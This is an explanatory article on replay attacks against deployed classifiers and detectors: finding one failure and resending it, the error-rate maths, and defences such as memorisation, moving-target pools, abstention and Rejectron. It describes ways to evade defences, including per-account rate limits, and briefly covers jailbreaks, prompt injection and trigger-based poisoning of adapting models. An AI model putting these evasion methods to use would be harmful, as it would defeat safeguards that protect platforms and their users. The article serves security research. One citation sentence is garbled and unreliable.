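# Replaying Discovered Failures Against Deployed AI Models

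## What it means to replay a model's failure

Replaying a failure means sending an AI model an input on which it has already failed. This takes little skill, because a person who has found a photograph that a filter misclassifies, or a message that gets a chatbot to break its rules, can send it repeatedly and share it with people who would never have found it themselves. The term *replay attack* has a different meaning in network security, where the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as resending a captured valid message to impersonate its sender.

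In December 2025, several AI systems made the same mistake about one image. After two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney, an AI-generated image spread on X in which a make-up artist seemed to be painting blood onto a smiling survivor. Many of the posts presented it as proof that the attack was staged, according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online*. Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* reports that Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot all classed the picture as real, as did three free image detectors, one of them with 99.4% confidence, and that users on X posted verdicts like these as evidence. Gizmodo's reporter then ran Google's check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image generators add to their output, and found the mark. EBU Spotlight's *The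 Bondi Beach terror attack* mentions other detectors that correctly rated the image as very probably artificial.

Whoever made the image may not have tested it on any detector first. But a forger who wanted a detector's approval could have made many versions and posted whichever passed. Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google Brain, had described this six years earlier in *A Research Agenda* (2019). He pointed out that an attacker needs only one fake that gets past the detector, and that the detector's approval then makes that fake more credible than it would have been without a detector.

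### Why a test score says so little

The detector in Goodfellow's example was correct about 99% of the time. Developers get such a figure by running the model once on each of a set of images it wasn't trained on and counting the mistakes. The share of mistakes estimates the error rate, r, which is the chance that the model fails on a new input of the same kind.

The estimate assumes that the images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every image, in training and in testing, comes from the same source with the same mix of contents. "Independent" means that the choice of the next image does not depend on the earlier ones, so it cannot depend on how the model answered them either.

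Attackers can violate either assumption, as Goodfellow (2018) told a security workshop in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. They can pick unusual inputs, such as his example of a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model could tag only as "material". They can also choose each input based on the model's last answer, trying different inputs until the model gets one wrong and then sending that one every time. From then on the traffic consists of copies of a single image, and a model that always answers the same way gets all of them wrong, despite its 99% accuracy on the test.

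Most research on attacks had studied only unusual inputs. The typical study took random images, altered each one slightly in whatever way did the most damage, and reported how often the model still classified them correctly. Goodfellow objected that this doesn't measure the worst case, because the starting images are still chosen at random. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the defences in this literature and found that all of them still made some errors on ordinary test images. They were therefore all vulnerable to a test set attack, in which someone tries unaltered inputs until the model fails on one, then reuses that input. Many of the defences had also raised the error rate on ordinary images, so an attacker would find a failure sooner.

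The search doesn't require expertise either. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. Some had dressed up a dachshund, while others had just photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone. A natural failure is an input, like the photos of the granola bar and traffic cone, that a model gets wrong even though nobody altered it to cause the error.

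That paper gives two views of what a developer should do about this. Its main text says that a model which errs on a larger share of possible inputs can only be easier to attack, so reducing ordinary error is a step towards security. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in a separate subsection. He argued that in most cases one should ask how easily an attacker can find the errors, whether other models share them, and whether they repeat, rather than how many there are. He also wanted tests to resemble deployment, including the presence of attackers. In one comparison he cited, an image classifier hardened against altered images was less accurate on ordinary ones, and it was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs. That calculation assumes a fixed share of attacks, but Goodfellow conceded that attackers may target the weaker model more often.

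The two positions disagree less than they seem to. A lower error rate makes the first failure harder to find, but it doesn't make that failure harder to reuse. And where each attempt takes almost no effort, as with an online image detector, the first failure was never hard to find.

### Finding, repeating, sharing

The attack has separate parts, and a defence that works on one can be useless on another. Someone has to find an input that makes the model fail, then someone has to send it again and get another failure. For the damage to spread, copies of the input also have to reach other people.

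The number of attempts an attacker needs to find a failure depends on the model's error rate and on how the attacker is allowed to change the input. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits by drawing a line across each image at a random angle. They needed a median of six queries to produce an error, without any knowledge of the model's workings. A developer can lengthen the search by improving the model, by letting it abstain (give no answer) when it is unsure, or by setting a rate limit, which caps how many queries an account may send in a given time.

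Repeating a failure depends on a different quantity, the repeatability q, which is the chance that a known failure occurs again when someone resends the same input. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so its q is 1 until somebody changes the model. A randomised model draws its output by chance, so its q can be anywhere from just above 0 to 1. Someone who resends a known failure n times can expect about q × n successes, regardless of r. Randomness lowers q, and so does a patch, which is a change to the model or its filters that stops the known failure. A rate limit has little effect on this step, since an attacker who has a working input may need only one query.

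Once copies of the input circulate, counting each account's queries is not much use either, because a thousand people can each send it once and look like ordinary users. The defender then needs a patch that covers everybody, or a monitor that compares queries from many accounts.

Images complicate the picture, since a shared copy is seldom exact. Platforms compress and resize what people upload, and many of those who passed on the Bondi picture had cropped out its background, where the melted cars gave it away. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) reports that *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026)

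The same detector can give very different scores to reposted versions of a single image, so q for a picture circulating online is below 1 even when the detector is deterministic. This variation does little to help the defender, because reposting also degrades the traces that detectors look for. A change of detector hinders the attacker more. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) found that evasions prepared against one detector work less well on others.

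### Errors that no model could remove

For many tasks, nobody can build a model that never errs. A Columbia University lecture gives the example of a spam filter whose only input is whether an email is all in capitals. If 70% of all-capitals emails are spam, the best possible rule labels them all spam and is wrong about the other 30%.

In general, if a share η of the inputs that look the same to the model are spam, the best rule errs on them with probability min(η, 1 − η). The average of this over all inputs is the irreducible error, or Bayes error. It depends on the information the model receives, so a filter that also received the words of the email would have a lower Bayes error. Other causes of irreducible error, according to a University of Arizona lecture, include noise, such as typing errors and broken sensors, and questions that have no single correct answer.

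Goodfellow thought it reasonable to believe that on many tasks this floor is well above the error rate at which a deterministic model could withstand replay. He gave no measurement, and the floor is hard to measure. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes an estimate for a standard set of small images that was higher than the error rate of an existing model, which cannot be right. The estimate relied on labels from people who had seen shrunken versions of the images, which were harder to make out.

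Fake images are an especially bad case. In theory, forgers with enough data and computation eventually produce fakes that follow the same distribution as real photographs, and a detector that looks only at the picture then does no better than chance. The forger still knows which pictures are fake, and so knows when the detector has made a mistake the forger can use.

The solution is to give the detector other evidence, and Goodfellow suggested cryptographic signatures on real media. Watermarks label artificial images instead, and one did identify the Bondi picture. They don't solve the problem completely. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had marked five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI when the people who posted them said otherwise, and Google updated the tool. Flagging more images across the board also risks flagging authentic ones. When NewsGuard tested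 detectors on 15 authentic images, ZeroGPT called three fake.

### What the attacker knows, and attacks made of text

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Many levels of knowledge fall between the two. Researchers have also used "black-box" loosely, so readers have to check each time whether the attacker could send trial queries and whether the answers included the model's confidence.

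Replay needs only black-box access, meaning the ordinary interface and the model's final answer. Further access changes how the attacker finds the failure. With white-box access, or just a private copy of the model, the attacker can search without facing any rate limit or monitoring, and the operator sees nothing until the finished input arrives.

The inputs that people share for language models are mostly text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Injection is possible because an application joins the operator's instructions and untrusted material into one prompt. The untrusted material may come from the user. It may also come from a web page or document that the model reads, in which case the attacker doesn't have to interact with the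 model directly.

People usually write such texts to cause the failure, so most are not natural failures. This matters when searching for failures but hardly at all afterwards. Text is better suited to replay than images in one respect, because a pasted message normally arrives unchanged. But chatbots commonly generate words partly at random, which can bring q below 1.

### When replay is cheap and when it is dear

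Goodfellow compared two situations. In one, a guard at the entrance to a secure building photographs each visitor, and a face recognition system checks the photo against a list of people allowed in. An attacker tries to pass as someone on the list by wearing glasses with a pattern that confuses the system. The attacker has to make each attempt in front of the guard, so a failure may lead to arrest, and returning the next day in different glasses is even riskier. The system must also mistake the attacker for someone on the list, because any other error won't get them in. Under these conditions a low error rate does deter attackers, so the test score regains some of its meaning.

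The other situation is the fake-image detector. The attacker uploads candidate images from a few anonymous accounts, at no risk, and watches which ones get through. It doesn't much matter which one does, because someone trying to damage a political cause has many damaging pictures to choose from. Once an image passes, anyone can repost it.

Goodfellow noticed a gap in the guard's protection. If the face recognition system is on sale, attackers can buy a copy, search for a weakness offline, and then turn up once with glasses they know will work. A low error rate still helps a little, because the attackers must recruit someone with both a suitable face and the nerve for the job. The attack is also awkward to share, because it pairs the glasses with one person's face. Gilmer and colleagues doubted the scenario for another reason. With a guard at the door, they argued, a good mask that fools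 both the guard and the camera works better than glasses that fool only the camera.

Without a guard present, face recognition is more like the upload site. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checked faces remotely for US state unemployment offices, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures or videos of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues list these attempts among real-world attacks. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

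How much a failed attempt hinders further attempts depends less on the kind of model than on what happens to the person who fails, which the operator can partly control. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a social media site might ban a user after the first pornographic upload. The user would then need a new account after each wrong guess, so the difficulty of the search would depend on how hard it is to open one.

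## The test set attack on an image classifier

The simplest target for replay is an image classifier that anyone can query without penalty. Gilmer and colleagues used the test set attack to check published defences for such classifiers. Well over fifty of the papers they surveyed shared rules that let the attacker leave an image unaltered. Most of the papers also assumed that the attacker had the test images, and so could try them until the classifier got one wrong.

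The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. The classifier gets better at altered images but often worse at ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers whose defences had this side effect.

They didn't calculate how much adversarial training shortens the attacker's search, but it can be calculated from later measurements. In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) compared a classifier of handwritten digits with an adversarially trained version of it. The training raised accuracy on digits altered by one simple method from 10% to 42%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.72% to 97.17%. An attacker who tries ordinary inputs at random needs 1/r attempts on average to find an error, where r is the error rate, so the training cut the search from about 357 attempts to about 35. On CIFAR-10,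 a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it cut the search from about six attempts to four.

The "Not Hotdog" app was reasonably accurate on everyday photos, but people fooled it without access to its workings and presumably without training in machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues treat the plain photographs, such as the one of the granola bar, as test set attacks carried out by real people. The tweets are limited evidence, because people post their successes and the tweets don't show how many photos each person tried first or whether the same photo fooled the app again.

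### Fewer errors, or errors that are harder to use

Gilmer and colleagues took the attack as a reason to reduce errors. They also wanted researchers to measure error on images with random noise, shifts and rotations, because an attacker without expertise can try those too. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) later gave evidence that the errors models make on noisy images and the errors attackers cause with tiny alterations have a common cause. If so, reducing one kind of error should help reduce the other.

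Gilmer and colleagues cite an earlier result that shows how far error rates might have to fall. On an artificial dataset, an attacker who could alter inputs reliably found errors even when the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. An attacker limited to unaltered inputs would have needed more than 100 million attempts on average to find an error.

In his dissent in the same paper, Goodfellow also argued against counting errors at all. The fast gradient sign method computes one particular alteration for each image. The altered images occupy no volume in the space of all possible images, yet nearly every one of them fools an undefended model, and they are easy to produce. A model could therefore have a tiny volume of errors and still be easy to attack.

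Goodfellow also asked whether models share their errors, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs that were hard for existing classifiers, and found that models not used in the selection failed on them too. One standard classifier got about 2% of them right, a drop of roughly 90 percentage points. Goodfellow (2018) cited a similar result for altered images. Researchers altered images until they fooled four models, then showed them to a fifth, which got at most 6% of them right. An attacker can therefore search for failures on a freely available model and use them against one that limits or records queries.

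In his workshop talk *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples*, Goodfellow (2019) complained that Gilmer and colleagues had used the test set attack to argue against studying machine learning security. This is a little unfair, because their paper, which he co-wrote, asks for more research on realistic attackers. His other complaint, that reducing r only delays the attacker, is more convincing.

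### What a 2% error rate becomes under attack

Goodfellow worked through a case with an error rate of r = 0.02 and an attacker who may send 10,000 images, the number in CIFAR-10's test set. The attacker needs 1/r = 50 tries on average to find the first mistake. If the attacker finds it on the 50th query and then repeats that image 9,950 times, the classifier gets 99.51% of the queries wrong. Without an attacker, it would have made about 200 mistakes.

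Goodfellow's general formula for the share of mistakes over m queries is (m − 1/r)/m. It gives 99.50% here because it leaves out the query that found the mistake. For any nonzero r, the share approaches 100% as m grows. Goodfellow also solved for r and found that keeping the share to 5% over 10,000 queries would require an r of roughly 0.0001.

That figure is about ten times too high. The formula uses the average number of tries for every attacker, but the actual number is random and varies widely. With r = 0.02, half of all attackers find a mistake within 35 tries, while about one in twenty needs more than 148. This variation hardly matters when attackers have 10,000 queries. With r = 0.0001, however, the average search takes all 10,000 queries, so the formula predicts no damage. Yet 63% of attackers would find a mistake before their queries ran out and could use the rest to repeat it.

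The exact answer is not much harder to derive. Query number t produces a mistake if the attacker has drawn at least one bad image by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − r)^t. Averaging this over all m queries gives the expected share of mistakes:

1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (rm)

For 10,000 queries, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Error rate r | Average tries to first mistake | Chance of finding any mistake | Goodfellow's formula | Exact expected share |
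|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 10% | below zero | 4.8% |

Holding the share to 5% thus requires an r of about 0.00001, or one mistake in roughly 97,000 images. This 5% is an average across attackers. About nine in ten find no mistakes, and the tenth gets mistakes on about half of the queries. The tolerable r is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so a classifier facing a million queries would need an r a hundred times lower.

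The correction strengthens Goodfellow's case, since he already doubted that any model could reach an error rate of 0.0001 on many tasks. It also shows that following the advice to reduce errors brings large gains only once the search takes about as many queries as the attacker can make, which for 10,000 queries means an r near 0.0001. Halving r from 2% to 1% only lowers the share of mistakes from 99.5% to 99.0%.

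### The fixed defences, one by one

Goodfellow applied this reasoning to the main defences of the time. Adversarial training leaves r unchanged or raises it. Certified defences come with a proof that no small alteration will change the model's answer, but this doesn't help if the answer to the unaltered image is already wrong. Better accuracy lengthens the search, but Goodfellow thought it would bring r to 0 only on tasks simple enough for someone to write down the correct rule exactly.

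A model that picks its label at random from a fixed distribution does somewhat better against this attack. The first mistake an attacker sees may not recur, so the attacker has to resend promising images and keep estimating how often the model mislabels each one. The attacker then has to choose between settling for an image the model mislabels 60% of the time and searching for a better one.

But this attacker still wins at least half the time if the most likely label is wrong on even one image. The correct label on that image can't be more probable than the wrong one, and the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the correct label has a probability of at most one half. In the long run, the model therefore errs on that image at least half the time, and exactly half the time only if the two labels are tied and no other label is possible. If the model gives a particular wrong label with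 probability 0.9, the image has a repeatability q of at least 0.9, and an attacker who keeps looking may well find such an image. If the correct label is always the most likely one, the model's error rate can stay below 50%, but the attacker can still concentrate on the image with the highest failure rate.

Abstaining by a fixed rule, such as declining to answer whenever confidence is low, turns some mistakes into non-answers and so reduces r. Suppose it cuts wrong answers from 2% of ordinary inputs to 0.1%, a great success by normal standards. The attacker now needs 1,000 tries instead of 50 to find a mistake, but still gets mistakes on 90% of 10,000 queries. Abstaining on everything would bring r to zero, but Goodfellow said in his talk that he found it hard to imagine reaching zero with only a little abstention. One reason for doubt is that models can be confidently wrong about ordinary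 images, and a confidence threshold would not catch those errors. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) describes a dataset of unaltered photographs that cause high-confidence errors in object detectors.

### Remembering every input

All of these defences apply the same rule to an input every time it arrives. Goodfellow called any such model a "sitting duck". To show that a model that changes can do better, he described a very simple classifier that stores every input it receives, answers new ones as usual, and abstains on any it has seen before.

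The attacker can now use each mistake only once. Repeating a known failure gets no answer, and trying new images produces mistakes at the ordinary rate, so on average at most a share r of the queries go wrong. In the example, that is 2% instead of 99.51%. Memorisation brings q down to zero for exact copies but doesn't make the classifier any more accurate.

An attacker can still force the classifier to abstain almost all the time, but that may be acceptable. A spam filter, for instance, can treat every message it abstains on as spam, so the spammer gains nothing by resending. A classifier that always has to answer could return a random label for repeated inputs. With k labels, that label is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, or 90% of the time with ten labels, so random labels help mainly against attackers who need one particular label.

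Goodfellow described memorisation as a "hello world" defence, after the trivial first program that beginners write, and considered it impractical. Its most obvious problem is that legitimate users also submit identical inputs. If two people receive the same email and both ask whether it is spam, the second gets no answer. Researchers wouldn't notice this on standard benchmarks, which rarely contain duplicates.

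This problem would be severe for a fake-image detector. People mostly want to check pictures that have gone viral, but only the first person to submit one would get a verdict. That person could be the forger, who might then have a screenshot of the detector calling the picture authentic. Anyone could also submit other people's genuine photographs early to stop the detector from confirming them for anyone else.

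An attacker can also add a little noise to a known failure so that it no longer matches the stored copy. The defender can reject approximate matches too, but a looser definition of a match rejects more legitimate inputs. Goodfellow did not analyse this arms race, though any defence based on query histories has to deal with it.

The defence fails completely if the attacker has a private copy of the model. With r = 0.02, screening about 500,000 ordinary images offline would yield 10,000 different mistakes. If the attacker then sends each of them once, no input repeats, so the classifier never abstains and gets all 10,000 wrong. Goodfellow hoped that a more sophisticated model could change so unpredictably after deployment that an attacker's knowledge of it would soon go out of date.

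### When only one mistake will do

The calculations so far assume that any mistake satisfies the attacker. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs a particular wrong label, so r must be replaced by the rate at which the model gives that label by mistake. Goodfellow roughly estimated this rate as r/k, where k is the number of labels. With r = 0.02 and ten labels, the average search grows from 50 tries to 500, and the attacker still gets the desired mistake on 95% of 10,000 queries. With 1,000 labels, as in the ImageNet collection of photographs, the average search grows to 50,000 tries and the expected share falls to about 9%.

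In speech recognition, the output is a whole sentence, so the number of possible labels is enormous. An attacker who waits for the system to mistranscribe an ordinary recording as one chosen sentence will probably never succeed. Goodfellow therefore thought the test set attack was much less interesting for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

Random models are also more robust here. Even if the label the attacker wants is the most likely one for an image, the model may output it with a probability as low as 1/k, whereas an attacker who accepts any mistake would succeed on the same image at least half the time.

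Dividing by k assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across labels, which is seldom true. A classifier is much more likely to mistake a dog for a wolf than for an airliner, so some target labels are easy to get and others may never appear. Filters often have just two labels, and the attacker cares about only one kind of mistake. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail, so the relevant r is the share of spam that gets through, which can be much higher or lower than the filter's overall error rate. A spammer who must deliver one specific advertisement also has fewer messages to try than one who will send anything.

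### The objection that this is only inaccuracy

A sceptic might say that the test set attack shows nothing new, because the developer had already reported a 2% error rate and somebody has only found one of the errors. On this view, calling it an attack adds nothing. Gilmer and colleagues come close to this view when they write that errors found by adversaries "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, an essay about their paper, calls the test set attack the "stupid attack".

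The objection is right that the error rate predicts how long the attacker takes to find an existing error. But it doesn't predict how often the classifier will be wrong once the attacker starts resending that error. If two classifiers both have a 2% error rate but only one memorises its inputs, the same attacker will get mistakes on at most 2% of queries to that one and 99.51% of queries to the other. A test score can't distinguish the two, because nobody resends the failures during the test.

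The share of mistakes is a good measure of damage only when repeating the failure repeats the harm. A spam message that gets past the filter 9,951 times reaches 9,951 inboxes, and each delivery does some harm. But if a phone app calls the same granola bar a hot dog thousands of times, nobody is worse off than after the first time. In a case like that, the sceptic could fairly say that 9,951 mistakes on one photograph are still just one mistake. A forged photograph lies between these cases, because a single approval may be enough for the forger, but each further approval can persuade somebody else.

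### Did anyone build models that keep changing?

Goodfellow proposed models that continue to change after deployment. This would end the usual separation between training a model and using it. That separation is useful because developers can test a frozen model thoroughly before releasing it, but nobody knows how to verify in advance that an endless series of updates will be safe.

He was fairly confident that such change was necessary but doubted that it was sufficient. It would probably have to be combined with abstention, limits on access, and asking people for the correct labels of suspicious inputs, since memorisation alone lets a system recognise a repeated input but not learn its correct label. He also warned that adding one of these components might bring no measurable benefit until the others were in place. This makes the proposal hard to refute, because a supporter can always blame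 a failure on a missing component.

Researchers took up the idea, which security engineers call a moving target defence. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019), published two months after Goodfellow's paper, argues that a static defence gives attackers time to find a way around it. It criticises an earlier system that chose at random among a few known models, because an attacker might build one image that fools all of them. The paper's own system generates new models locally and combines their answers.

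Amich and colleagues built on Goodfellow's argument and tested replay directly. Their system keeps a pool of ten models, made by slightly altering copies of the same base model and retraining each copy on differently transformed images. For each input, it uses the answer of the most confident suitable model. After 1,000 queries, a new pool replaces the old one.

To test replay, the researchers altered images until the images fooled the first pool, then sent the successful ones to the next four pools. About 87% of the handwritten-digit images no longer worked, which puts q at about 0.13. On CIFAR-10, the harder task, only 21% stopped working, so q was about 0.79 and most of the known failures remained usable after the models were replaced. This fits the evidence that different models share mistakes, and these models were also derived from the same original model.

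A new pool also can't stop an attacker from starting a new search. The CIFAR-10 system still mislabelled about 17% of ordinary photographs, so an attacker would need around six tries to find a new failure, and could then repeat it until the pool expired. If the attacker sent all 1,000 queries, the exact formula gives an expected 99.5% mistakes. For the digits, where the error rate was 0.42%, it gives about 77%. In a busy service, other people's queries would also use up the pool, leaving the attacker less time. The model has to change faster than attackers can find new failures, which is why Goodfellow suggested rate limits.

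In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) presented dent, a defence that tunes a small part of the model on each batch of inputs to make its predictions more confident. They reported accuracy gains of over 20 percentage points against altered images on CIFAR-10, and argued that an attacker never faces the same defence twice. That argument doesn't hold against replay. Dent resets after every batch and its adjustments involve no randomness, so an attacker who resends an entire batch should get the same answers.

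Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine similar methods, though not dent. None significantly outperformed a good fixed model, and four weakened the model they were added to. One defence with a reported accuracy of 51% on attacked images scored 3.7%, and took 518 times as long as the plain model to produce an answer. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) then reported that a fixed method outperformed adaptive ones, and questioned whether a model needs to adapt to individual inputs. These results are evidence against particular designs more than against Goodfellow's argument, because the attackers made new alterations to images instead of resending old failures.

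A model that learns from incoming data also gives attackers a new way to cause errors. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) showed that someone who controls as little as 5% of a batch can cause errors on other users' unaltered inputs. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes an adapting model misclassify any input carrying a chosen trigger while behaving normally on everything else. This makes replay much more dangerous, because the attacker can teach the model a repeatable failure instead of having to search for one.

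Researchers are still working on defences that change the model. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), for example, proposes a periodically updated pool of models to detect falsified grid data. But *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, still lists defences that evolve with the attacker's behaviour as an open problem. The obstacles it names include delays in learning which attacks succeeded and high false positive rates when the traffic shifts. It recommends testing such defences on a continuing stream of queries from an adaptive attacker and measuring the cumulative harm.

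## Abstention: a contest that forbade confident mistakes, and a theorem

A classifier that may decline to answer could in principle avoid every mistake by answering only when it is right. In September 2018, researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI, including Goodfellow, proposed a contest to find such a classifier. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules and lists guess-and-check, the method behind the test set attack, among the ways to fool a model.

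The task was to tell birds from bicycles. People find this very easy, and a standard classifier can score perfectly when nobody is trying to fool it. A classifier had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for each image. Attackers would get its source code and trained weights, and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, mention photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models as examples.

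At least three people would then check each picture. It counted only if all of them were sure that it showed one of the two objects and not the other, and if the object was whole, unobstructed and filled at least half the image. These conditions helped the defenders and removed irreducible error from the task, since pictures that people disagreed about did not count. Brown and colleagues conceded that avoiding all confident mistakes may be possible only on unambiguous tasks like this one.

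A classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the rules limited abstention. An entry had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly and could abstain on the rest. It could abstain on all other images without limit. A defender might exploit this by building a classifier that recognised the private images and abstained on everything else, so the organisers reserved the right to run extra tests.

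A model lost if it made one confident mistake on a valid picture. Brown and colleagues wanted models that make no such mistakes, not even ones that are hard to find. Replay gives another reason for this rule, and the contest included a form of replay. The organisers planned to publish the attackers' pictures every week, and each new defence had to withstand all the earlier pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days with prize money offered for breaking it would win half the prize pool.

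### How far the contest got

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two changed the pixels of an image, and the third shifted and rotated it. The scoreboard in *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the contest's code repository, gives each model's accuracy on the 80% of images where its confidence was highest. An undefended classifier got 92.2% on the shifted and rotated images, but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on all three.

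This was a much easier test than the contest itself, because fixed attacks can't adapt to a defence. Brown and colleagues had shown that a good score might mean little. They completely stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to each image and hiding the model's confidence, but this didn't solve the underlying problem.

According to an April 2020 status note preserved by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were verifying the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The full contest seems never to have opened. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, still dates the repository's last change to September 2020. The contest therefore never showed whether a classifier can answer 80% of ordinary pictures and still make no confident mistakes when attackers may send anything.

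Later theory suggests that making any such classifier safer would worsen its performance on ordinary inputs. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that a classifier with two labels and an option to abstain can become more robust to altered inputs only by doing worse on ordinary ones, whatever method it uses to decide when to abstain. They found the same trade-off in experiments on handwritten digits.

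### Looking at the whole batch

The contest's rules treated each picture separately. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues argued, as Goodfellow had, that replay defeats any classifier that decides in advance where to abstain. They proposed letting the classifier see a whole batch of unlabeled inputs before it decides which ones to answer. A thousand copies of one input stand out in a batch even if a single copy looks normal.

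In their model, the developer first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples of ordinary inputs. The attacker knows h, the correct rule and the algorithm the developer uses to decide when to abstain. Given a batch of n new ordinary inputs, the attacker can replace any number of them with anything. The algorithm then examines the altered batch and chooses which inputs to abstain on.

The theorem limits two quantities at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does, the classifier gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the altered batch. It also rejects at most a share ε of the ordinary inputs that the batch contained before the attacker changed it. Here

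ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class of possible rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination.

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the batch's remaining inputs as possible.
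2. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever they disagree, and search again.
3. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer everything that is left.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds.

A short proof shows that few errors remain. The correct rule belongs to the class and fits the training labels, so the search considers it. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never needs to know which of two disagreeing rules is right. It also rejects few ordinary inputs, because it never rejects a training example and new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution.

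### An example on a line

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and has to learn the score at which spam begins. The class of such threshold rules has a VC dimension of 1. A threshold can put any single message on either side, but it cannot label the lower-scoring of two messages spam and the higher-scoring one legitimate.

Among 2,000 training messages, the highest score for a legitimate message is 49.97 and the lowest for spam is 50.03. Any threshold between the two fits the training data. The filter happens to use 50.03, but the correct threshold is 49.98. A spammer discovers that a message scoring 50.00 gets through and sends 1,000 copies, which arrive along with 1,000 ordinary messages. A filter that can't abstain delivers every copy.

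Rejectron finds a rule with a threshold just above 49.97. This rule gives the same labels as the filter on all 2,000 training messages but different labels on the 1,000 copies, which are half the batch. The algorithm therefore abstains on every score between the two thresholds. If ordinary scores are spread evenly, about 0.06% of them fall in this range, so on average the algorithm abstains on fewer than one of the 1,000 ordinary messages.

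The spammer would have done better to send fewer copies. With n = 2,000 and δ = 5%, the formula gives an ε of about 11%, or 223 messages. If the spammer sends 200 copies in a batch of 2,000, the disagreement is too small for the algorithm to act on, and all 200 get through.

The defender can choose a smaller ε, but the limit on rejected ordinary inputs then rises to roughly 2d · log₂(2n)/(εn). For thresholds and a batch of one million, a guarantee that allows errors on 0.1% of the batch also allows up to 4.2% of ordinary inputs to be rejected. That error rate still permits 1,000 successful copies, so the guarantee suits a defender who wants to limit the volume of spam much better than one who needs to prevent every success.

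Goldwasser and colleagues also tested replay on images of eight handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each, so exact matching would not have caught them. These copies made up half the test batch. A simplified version of the algorithm trained a second model to tell training images from batch images, and abstained on any image that this model scored as too likely to come from the batch. With a suitable cut-off, the algorithm made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

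For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but judges each image separately. It rejected 21% of ordinary letters and had an error rate of 0.02% on them, but its reported error rate on the attack was 76.78%. A batch that included so many correctly answered ordinary letters could not have an error rate that high, so the figure presumably covers only the copies.

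### What the guarantee requires

Most deployed models, such as chatbots, have to answer immediately and can't wait for a batch of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could classify images immediately, then run the algorithm once a day to block offensive images that had slipped through. This helps where later removal undoes most of the harm, but it can't take back instructions that a chatbot has already given, or a screenshot of a detector calling a forgery authentic. Working on batches has one advantage against shared failures. The algorithm ignores who sent each input, so a thousand copies stand out just as much whether they come from one person or a thousand.

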